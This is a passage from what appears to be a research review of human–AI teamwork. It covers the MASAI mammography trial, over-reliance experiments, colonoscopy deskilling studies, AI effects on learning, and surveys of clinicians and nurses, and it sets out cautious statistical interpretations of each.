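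This is a clearer gain than Goh found, but the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which made a gain easier to show. Doctors with the assistant did not score significantly better than the AI alone. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who could not see it. The difference was too uncertain to establish over-reliance, and judging by the second group, doctors would probably have made many of these mistakes anyway.

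The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. It raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the pattern, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors in the same study had done. The "hardest" cases therefore include some on which those doctors were unlucky.

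### Whether a better AI makes a better team

Testing the strong claim requires varying the quality of the AI while keeping the task the same, which few experiments do. Dell'Acqua did this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told those with an AI in advance how good it was. The recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did better than those with the 85% accurate one. According to the HBS AI Institute, they spent longer on each application, were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, and learned where their AI was weak.

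Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random, so the recruiters' own ability is unlikely to explain the difference. This is direct evidence that a technical improvement can make the joint result worse. However, the recruiters knew from the start how accurate their AI was, while staff in most workplaces have to find out, and some never do. A good enough AI makes up for the lost attention, as in Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, because a recruiter who blindly followed an AI that is 99% accurate would be right about 99% of the time.

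Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, did not find that the more capable of two AI models helped people less. They analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39% and GPT-4o alone got 71%. After allowing for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. GPT-4o was 32 points better than Llama alone but helped people only 8 points more, and even that difference was uncertain.

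In the 2024 pooled analysis, people also improved more over working alone when the AI was better than they were. The effect Dell'Acqua found can happen, but a better AI more often seems to produce a better team. The gain is smaller than expected from the AI's own scores.

Riedl and Weidmann's data also contain an exception to the average loss in the pooled analyses. People in conversation with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. When the researchers applied the same method to an older experiment, in which people saw fixed advice and could not reply, people did worse with the advice than without it on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question the AI may therefore matter a great deal. Or the conversation may have given the AI several attempts and some hints, in which case a fairer test of the AI alone would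 also allow it more than one attempt.

The people who worked best alone did not always work best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from working with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. An employer that assigns its strongest experts to supervise AI may therefore not be choosing the best supervisors.

### The MASAI trial

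In most of these experiments, people received an AI's assessment but otherwise worked as usual. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southern Sweden, also changed how many radiologists read each image. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI.

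Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the new procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start and made every decision. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the image without the marks. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the researchers told radiologists to call the woman back for further tests unless it was obviously a false alarm.

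The researchers chose this design to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists who knew the score to be more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The same tendency misled radiologists in the planted-error experiments, but it helps when the score is usually right. An early analysis of about 40,000 women screened with AI shows how strongly cancers were concentrated among those with high scores.

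| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

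| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without wrongly recalling more healthy women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its target without showing that AI reduces interval cancers.

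Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more than standard reading, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 are probably cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening, in which case finding them earlier can save a life, or cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case finding them leads to needless treatment.

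Some of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without. About half of the extra ones were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, in a comment on the early results reported by Springer Medicine, said it was important to find out whether the additional in situ cases were overdiagnosed. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

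These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study in which readers overlooked cancers that the AI had missed, because AI errors are much rarer in ordinary screening than in that study. The MASAI radiologists may also have overlooked cancers because the AI score was low, but most of those would later have appeared as interval cancers. Interval cancers were no more common with AI, so the benefits of the new procedure at least roughly made up for any cancers missed this way.

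MASAI is strong evidence against the view that adding AI usually makes a careful human process less safe. It is weaker evidence about why the new process worked, because the researchers introduced the software and the new reading procedure together. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every image with AI, and none in which one radiologist read most images without it. The results are consistent with joint optimisation, but accurate software might have done nearly as well in the old procedure.

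The trial did not measure the time saved, although Lång and colleagues estimated it in the early analysis at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour. It involved only sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, at one clinic, using one AI system with one type of scanner. Nobody tested how well they read without AI afterwards. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time.

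*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains elsewhere. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened after AI was introduced. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study randomised the women, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### Should a much better AI decide alone?

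If an AI is more accurate than the person checking it, and the person makes its results worse, an organisation could remove the person. This would be a technical solution to over-reliance, under-reliance and inattention.

Whether it works depends on what the person does with the AI's answers. Ignoring the cost of their time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if

*q* · *d* > (1 − *q*) · *f*

where *q* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. In Berger's data, *q* was 23%, *d* about 45% and *f* about 18%. People corrected about 10 errors in every 100 cases and introduced about 14.

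The condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and *d* stays at 45%, a reviewer who spoils more than about 0.9% of right answers does more harm than good. Even a very good professional might spoil more than that. But if letting an AI error through does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, the reviewer can spoil up to about 9% of right answers before doing more harm than good.

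Some AI systems already do well without a person checking each answer. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system for detecting eye disease met its targets with no specialist reviewing its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 93 to 104%).

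MASAI's early figures suggest a more limited version, in which AI alone clears only the mammograms it scores as low-risk. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. If the AI had cleared those images alone, radiologists would have done about two thirds fewer readings and missed at most 2.5% of the cancers they found. At 50 readings an hour, each of those six cancers took about 100 hours to find, and spending that time on the high-risk images might save more lives. But six is a small number, and the radiologists knew the scores were low, so they may have overlooked cancers that a reader without the scores would have found. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

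The argument is weaker when the choice includes better ways of combining people and AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. Mixed groups did better still, because people often knew the answer when the models failed. Adding even one person to a group of models, or one model to a group of people, improved the result.

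These groups were only simulated, by combining answers that people and models had given separately. Nobody had to judge an AI's advice, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance could occur. A hospital using such groups would have to pay several doctors to diagnose each case, and they would see patients rather than written summaries. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes for people to correct. Still, a person's own answer can add useful information to that of a more accurate AI, even if the person would make the AI's results worse by reviewing them.

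The argument for removing the human therefore holds for many individual decisions. A human check on every case is likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is much more accurate than people, errors in either direction do similar harm, and people cannot tell when the AI is wrong. It may be reasonable to keep the check for legal accountability, but the organisation should not count it as a safety measure.

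Even without that check, and however accurate the AI is, people still have to choose where to use it and how to weigh its errors. The MASAI researchers chose a score of 10 as the threshold for bringing in a second radiologist, but a hospital with fewer radiologists or a different view of false alarms might choose another.

People also have to monitor the AI's performance, because a system can do worse in use than its developers expected. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already used in hospitals that scored it 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This monitoring takes far fewer people than checking every case, but the monitors need a source of correct answers that does not depend on the AI, such as the cancer registry and tissue samples the MASAI researchers used.

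Someone also has to take over when the AI fails. In MASAI's early analysis, the software gave no score for 306 of 39,996 women. The clinic could send their mammograms for standard double reading because it still had radiologists who read without AI.

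## Studies of lost skills and skills never learned

After ten years of AI-assisted reading, a clinic like the one in the MASAI trial might have no radiologists left who can read mammograms well without AI. Many health workers fear this, but it is hard to measure because people can do badly without AI for several reasons.

People who use AI may have lost a skill they once had, which is called deskilling. Others may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, a term it takes from Berzin and Topol, who also warn of mis-skilling, or learning something wrong from the AI's errors. Still others may have the skill but try less hard, because they are used to software catching what they miss.

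| | Before using AI | Tested without AI afterwards | After a few weeks without AI, or with a strong reason to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Could do the task | Worse than before | Recovers gradually, with practice |
| Skill never learned | Could not do it | Worse than people who learned without AI | Still cannot do it without training |
| Less effort | Could do the task | Worse than before | Recovers almost at once |

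To tell lost skills from skills never learned, researchers have to test how people perform without AI, both before and after they use it. They also need a comparison group that does the same work over the same period without AI, because a change in the patients or the season could look like an effect of the software. For skills never learned, the best design randomly assigns beginners to learn with or without AI. To separate lost skill from reduced effort, researchers need a later retest or a direct measure of effort, such as how long a doctor spends looking.

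Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that the test should come after a delay and include unfamiliar problems, because people can perform well during practice and retain little. Fan also distinguishes the kind of help an experimenter assigns from how a person uses it. For example, students given only hints may read them passively, while students given complete answers may check every line. Experimenters can randomise the type of help, but none of the experiments Fan reviews randomised how people used it.

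### Two colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying lost skills because doctors already record how well they do it. They inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancers. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination.

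Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years. The centres installed AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

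Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and the other six had done more.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
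|---|---|---|
| Unassisted examinations | 795 before AI, 648 after | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after |
| AI in the later period | On some days, off on others | Removed |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as the doctor judged it |
| Patients | No inflammatory bowel disease | 13% had inflammatory bowel disease |
| Experienced doctors' success rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
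| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors' success rate | None took part | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors were less likely to find something in the later period. The Polish ratio is adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms. The Norwegian ratios are adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients.

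For experienced doctors, the two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, although their results seem to contradict each other. From a starting rate of 28%, that range means a fall to between 23% and 26%, so a real loss of 2 to 5 percentage points would fit both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the two ratios about 7% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, since the studies counted different things.

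The outcome measure could explain part of the gap. Doctors who became slightly careless might miss mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure ignores. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

The mix of patients in the Polish study also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several patient characteristics, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come. In a critique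 titled *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show whether they hurried.

The detection rate on days with AI is a further reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but lower than the 28.4% before the doctors had AI. If the software helps and the patients were similar, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. The doctors' attention may have declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall on AI-free days had nothing to do with the doctors.

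If the doctors did get worse, reduced effort is a more likely cause than lost skill. Nearly half of their later examinations were still unassisted, so they kept practising, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on.

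Pedersen and colleagues offer a related explanation for the difference between the countries. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Reduced effort would follow this pattern. However, the Norwegian study reports one average for the whole period after AI was removed, so it doesn't show whether detection dipped at first and then recovered.

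A third study weakens this explanation. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. As in Poland, they had AI for some examinations but not others. Yet in examinations without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden some loss of skill, and the study did not randomise patients, but a general decline as large as the Polish one should have been visible.

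The Norwegian results also have weaknesses as evidence against skill loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI (26.7%) than before it (28.3%). If they largely ignored the software, removing it would make little difference to them, and the results would be weak evidence about doctors who depend on it.

The inexperienced doctors' success rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, and was 36.3% afterwards. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. Once the analysis allows for who did the examinations, almost no change remains between the first and last phases. These were about 17 months apart, and doctors in training might have been expected to improve in that time. The AI may have prevented some learning, or the doctors may already have reached their plateau. Only a comparison with similar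 doctors who never used AI could show which.

The *Nature* news article *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) overstates the evidence when it presents the Polish study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. Sánchez classes the study as an early signal, and Budzyń and colleagues, in a later reply to critics, call it "hypothesis-generating". Together, the three studies are compatible with a modest, perhaps temporary, drop in unassisted detection at some clinics, but none shows that experienced doctors lost a skill. A trial that randomly assigned whole clinics to have AI or not, and then switched it off everywhere, would be much more informative.

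### Learning with an AI at hand

Random assignment is easier when the skill takes an hour to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the tasks.

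Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance by either measure (p = 0.01). The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

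The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. This matters for human oversight because anyone who supervises AI-written code needs to be able to find its errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

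| How they used the AI | People | Minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
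| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI (67%). This doesn't show that asking for explanations removes the harm, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers, who would have scored above 67% without AI. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that one way of using AI causes better learning. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

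The trial is good evidence that an AI assistant can stop people learning something new, at least in the short term. It did not test whether people lose old skills, because nobody in it knew Trio beforehand. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show what either group remembered a month later. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, for a flat fee. The gap might be smaller if an employer gives people time to learn, and the same or worse if deadlines are tight.

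*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 that randomly varied the type of help students received. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

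According to Fan, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group on practice problems and 17% worse in a later exam without it. (This 17% is relative to the no-AI group's scores, while the engineers' 17 is a difference in percentage points.) Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better than the no-AI group in practice, but the two groups' exam scores were not detectably different. Limiting the AI to hints seems to have prevented most of the harm, though the trial does not rule out a small loss. A teacher or manager who saw only the assisted work would have greatly overestimated how much people were learning.

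Other experiments that Fan reviews had mixed results. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI help lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways. But Contractor and Reyes, in a supervised test of 211 people, found that access to an AI assistant raised unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

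An AI can also leave all the practice to the learner. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The evidence therefore fits the idea that people learn less when the AI does the part of the work that would have taught them, but it does not support a general claim that people learn less with AI. Fan considers even the narrower idea a strong candidate rather than an established fact.

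Results so far for trainee professionals are mostly encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people learned to stitch a kidney wound with a surgical robot, and software showed some of them the path an expert's instruments would take. In three test sessions with the software turned off, the group that had trained with guidance did better than the control group, and at the final test it was ahead on six key measures. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study used past records of only six doctors, and differences in such a small group could have many other causes.

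In both cases the software showed learners where to look or move, but they still had to do the procedure, whereas the engineers' assistant could do the whole task. That may explain the different results better than any difference between medicine and programming. It also suggests that findings about polyp detectors should not reassure employers whose junior staff have AI draft entire documents.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer competitive programmers practise in a style consistent with AI help, and that differences in existing skill do not explain this. It does not claim that AI caused the change. Fan also describes a learning platform on which, after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. The likely reason is that some used AI during the unsupervised tests.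 In early versions of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 25 to 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. Online tests that employers send to staff may therefore mainly measure the quality of the AI the staff use.

### Accountants and pilots

Older automation has been used long enough to show its long-term effects. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila describes an accounting company whose software had handled much of its fixed-asset work, such as tracking how equipment loses value and reporting it for tax. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Lenharo reports that the accountants had used it for more than a decade. When the company stopped using it, the accountants could no longer do several routine tasks.

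The company found out only after a client noticed errors in reports that the accountants had prepared by hand. It had to pay the software's maker to correct the reports, and the staff had to relearn the work. The accountants were trying to do the job and did not know how, so reduced effort cannot explain the errors.

Besides forgetting some of what they knew, the accountants had stopped following changes in tax law because the software's maker did that for them. Even someone who remembered the old rules perfectly would have made mistakes. Staff who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the work. The 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues covers one company and had no test from before the software, so how much each of these contributed is unknown. It does show that an organisation can lose the ability to do routine work without noticing.

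How well pilots perform without automation depends on which skill researchers test. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

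This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected operators' skill at fine control of a process to fade. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) supports that expectation more. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

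Budzyń and colleagues cite the second study as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. That is plausible, but long-haul pilots also make fewer landings because their flights are longer, so they would get less practice than short-haul pilots even with identical automation. Both experiments show differences between pilots rather than a loss of skill, because neither tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. They do suggest that a manager should not judge whether staff can take over from an AI by watching them operate the controls, since working out what is happening may be the weaker skill.

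### When losing a skill does no harm

People have lost many skills to technology without much regret. GPS has eroded people's ability to navigate, as Lenharo notes, but most people still reach their destinations. If an AI does a task better than people and is always available, they can spend their time on something else.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the Polish study in a letter to the journal, calling the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

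A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Let *g* be the improvement when the AI is on, *l* the loss when it is off, both compared with the time before AI, and *u* the share of the time it is off. The organisation is better off overall if

(1 − *u*) · *g* > *u* · *l*

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If that gain is real and doctors' detection rate without AI is 6 points lower than it used to be, AI improves detection overall as long as it is off less than 57% of the time. In a clinic whose system fails one day in a hundred, the lost skill would hardly affect overall detection.

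But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the gain, because the doctors in them may already have become worse at working without AI. If the 8-point gain includes the whole 6-point loss, the true improvement is only 2 points, and detection would fall below its original level if the AI were off more than 25% of the time. Occasional outages would still not cancel the improvement. In the raw Polish figures, however, detection with AI was lower than before AI arrived. If that drop reflects the doctors and not their patients, there was no gain, and even an AI that was never off would not make up the loss.

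The calculation changes when failures are dangerous. If an hour without the AI does 1,000 times as much harm as an hour with it does good, the AI must be available more than 99.9% of the time for the good to outweigh the harm. An average also leaves out the problem Bainbridge described, that people usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

Reliable software can still leave its users exposed to the effects of lost skills. The accountants' software worked almost flawlessly, and they got into trouble because the company stopped using it. A supplier can raise its price or go out of business, and a customer can change systems for reasons unrelated to errors. Still, the accounting manager told the researchers that the software had been highly beneficial and that complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right about the benefit, since a decade of saved labour could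 easily be worth more than one bad episode of relearning, provided the work could wait while they relearned it.

People may also need the skill while the AI is working. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that colonoscopy AI has improved the detection of adenomas more than that of serrated polyps, a flatter kind of growth that can also become cancer. A doctor who waits for the software to mark something may miss the polyps it detects poorly, so doctors still need to be able to find polyps themselves.

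Any judgement about which skills people still need is partly a prediction. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and understanding in their quiz because they expect people to go on supervising AI-written code. They left out code-writing questions, partly because they expect remembering exact commands to matter less as AI improves. If AI becomes much better than people at finding its own errors, some of the skills they tested may become unnecessary too.

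A wrong guess that a skill is no longer needed is easier to correct when people have lost the skill than when nobody has learned it. The accountants could relearn, and others in their profession still knew the rules. Rinta-Kahila worries that the next generation of programmers, accountants and lawyers may never understand the foundations of their work if AI takes over the basic tasks that beginners used to do. If a whole profession trained that way, an employer that needed the skill again would find few people to hire and few to teach it.

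## Surveys and usage records of AI at work

Testing how well people work without AI is slow, and few workplaces allow it. Surveys reach many more workers, but they record only what people believe about their own work. Software companies also record what their users do, such as how often users let an AI act without asking permission.

### What workers report

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of work tasks. They asked when the workers thought critically while using AI, and how the AI affected the effort this took. Workers with more confidence in the AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, and those with more confidence in their own skills tended to apply more (THE Journal,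 *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking*, 2025).

Confidence in AI may make people careless, or people may be confident because the AI is good at the task, in which case checking less can be sensible. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many outputs were wrong and how many of those errors the workers caught. Surveying the workers can't provide both numbers, because they can't report errors they didn't notice.

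Lenharo writes that 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians are worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI, a claim that has been widely repeated. The same percentages appear in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026. Ipsos asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?" without specifying whose skills. Among patients, who were almost certainly not thinking of their own clinical skills, 68% were also concerned. With so few respondents, the difference between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance.

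The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) separates the possible meanings. It covered 1,692 physicians, 1,163 of whom answered the question about skills.

| What US physicians were concerned about | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| "Deskilling", with nobody specified (Wolters Kluwer) | 77% |
| Loss of skills in current students and residents (American Medical Association) | 70% |
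| Loss of skills in colleagues (American Medical Association) | 40% |
| Loss of skills in themselves (American Medical Association) | 28% |

Physicians may be right to worry most about trainees, who could never learn a skill that AI performs for them. Physicians may also underestimate the risk to themselves. More were concerned about colleagues' skills (40%) than about their own (28%), but this does not prove that they underestimate it, because a physician has many colleagues and may expect only some of them to lose skills. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty.

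In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77% said they verified AI output. These answers are weak evidence of how well clinicians catch errors. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, flawed advice lowered scores even among physicians trained to evaluate AI output. Wolters Kluwer also sells information products to clinicians, so it benefits if they want trusted sources for checking AI output.

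### Nurses who disagree with the software

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members in early 2024. According to Advisory Board (2024), more than 2,300 nurses and members responded. Half said their employers used algorithms to work out from electronic records how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of that half, 69%, or about a third of all respondents, said their own assessments differed from the computer's. According to the union's magazine, 29% could not override the system when they disagreed with it.

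Later accounts have exaggerated these results. Nogueira and Gleason write in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* that 69% of nurses say the algorithm "routinely contradicts what they know is right" and that most cannot override it. But a nurse could truthfully report a difference after seeing only a few, so the 69% figure does not show that contradictions are routine. The union's figure for nurses who could not override the system is well under half.

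Some disagreement is almost inevitable. Suppose a nurse and an algorithm each sort patients into two groups, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18% of patients, and the algorithm will be right in half of those cases. A nurse who assesses ten patients has an 86% chance of disagreeing with the algorithm at least once.

The union also campaigns for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care, and members with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The override figure is still the more useful of the two, because nurses are in a good position to know whether they can overrule a system, even if they can't know how often they would be right to do so.

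Newer surveys also find little trust. In *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a report on a 2026 survey, 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure. Only 19% believed nurses had a real say in choosing the tools, which is far from Cherns's principle that people should help design their own jobs. Yet McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that the vast majority of nurses surveyed believed AI could help improve care. The two results are compatible, since nurses can expect AI to become useful and still distrust the tools they have now.

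### How experts rank over-reliance

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity, but 8th when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 111 claimed expertise in over-reliance. All 272 could choose any risk as a top concern.

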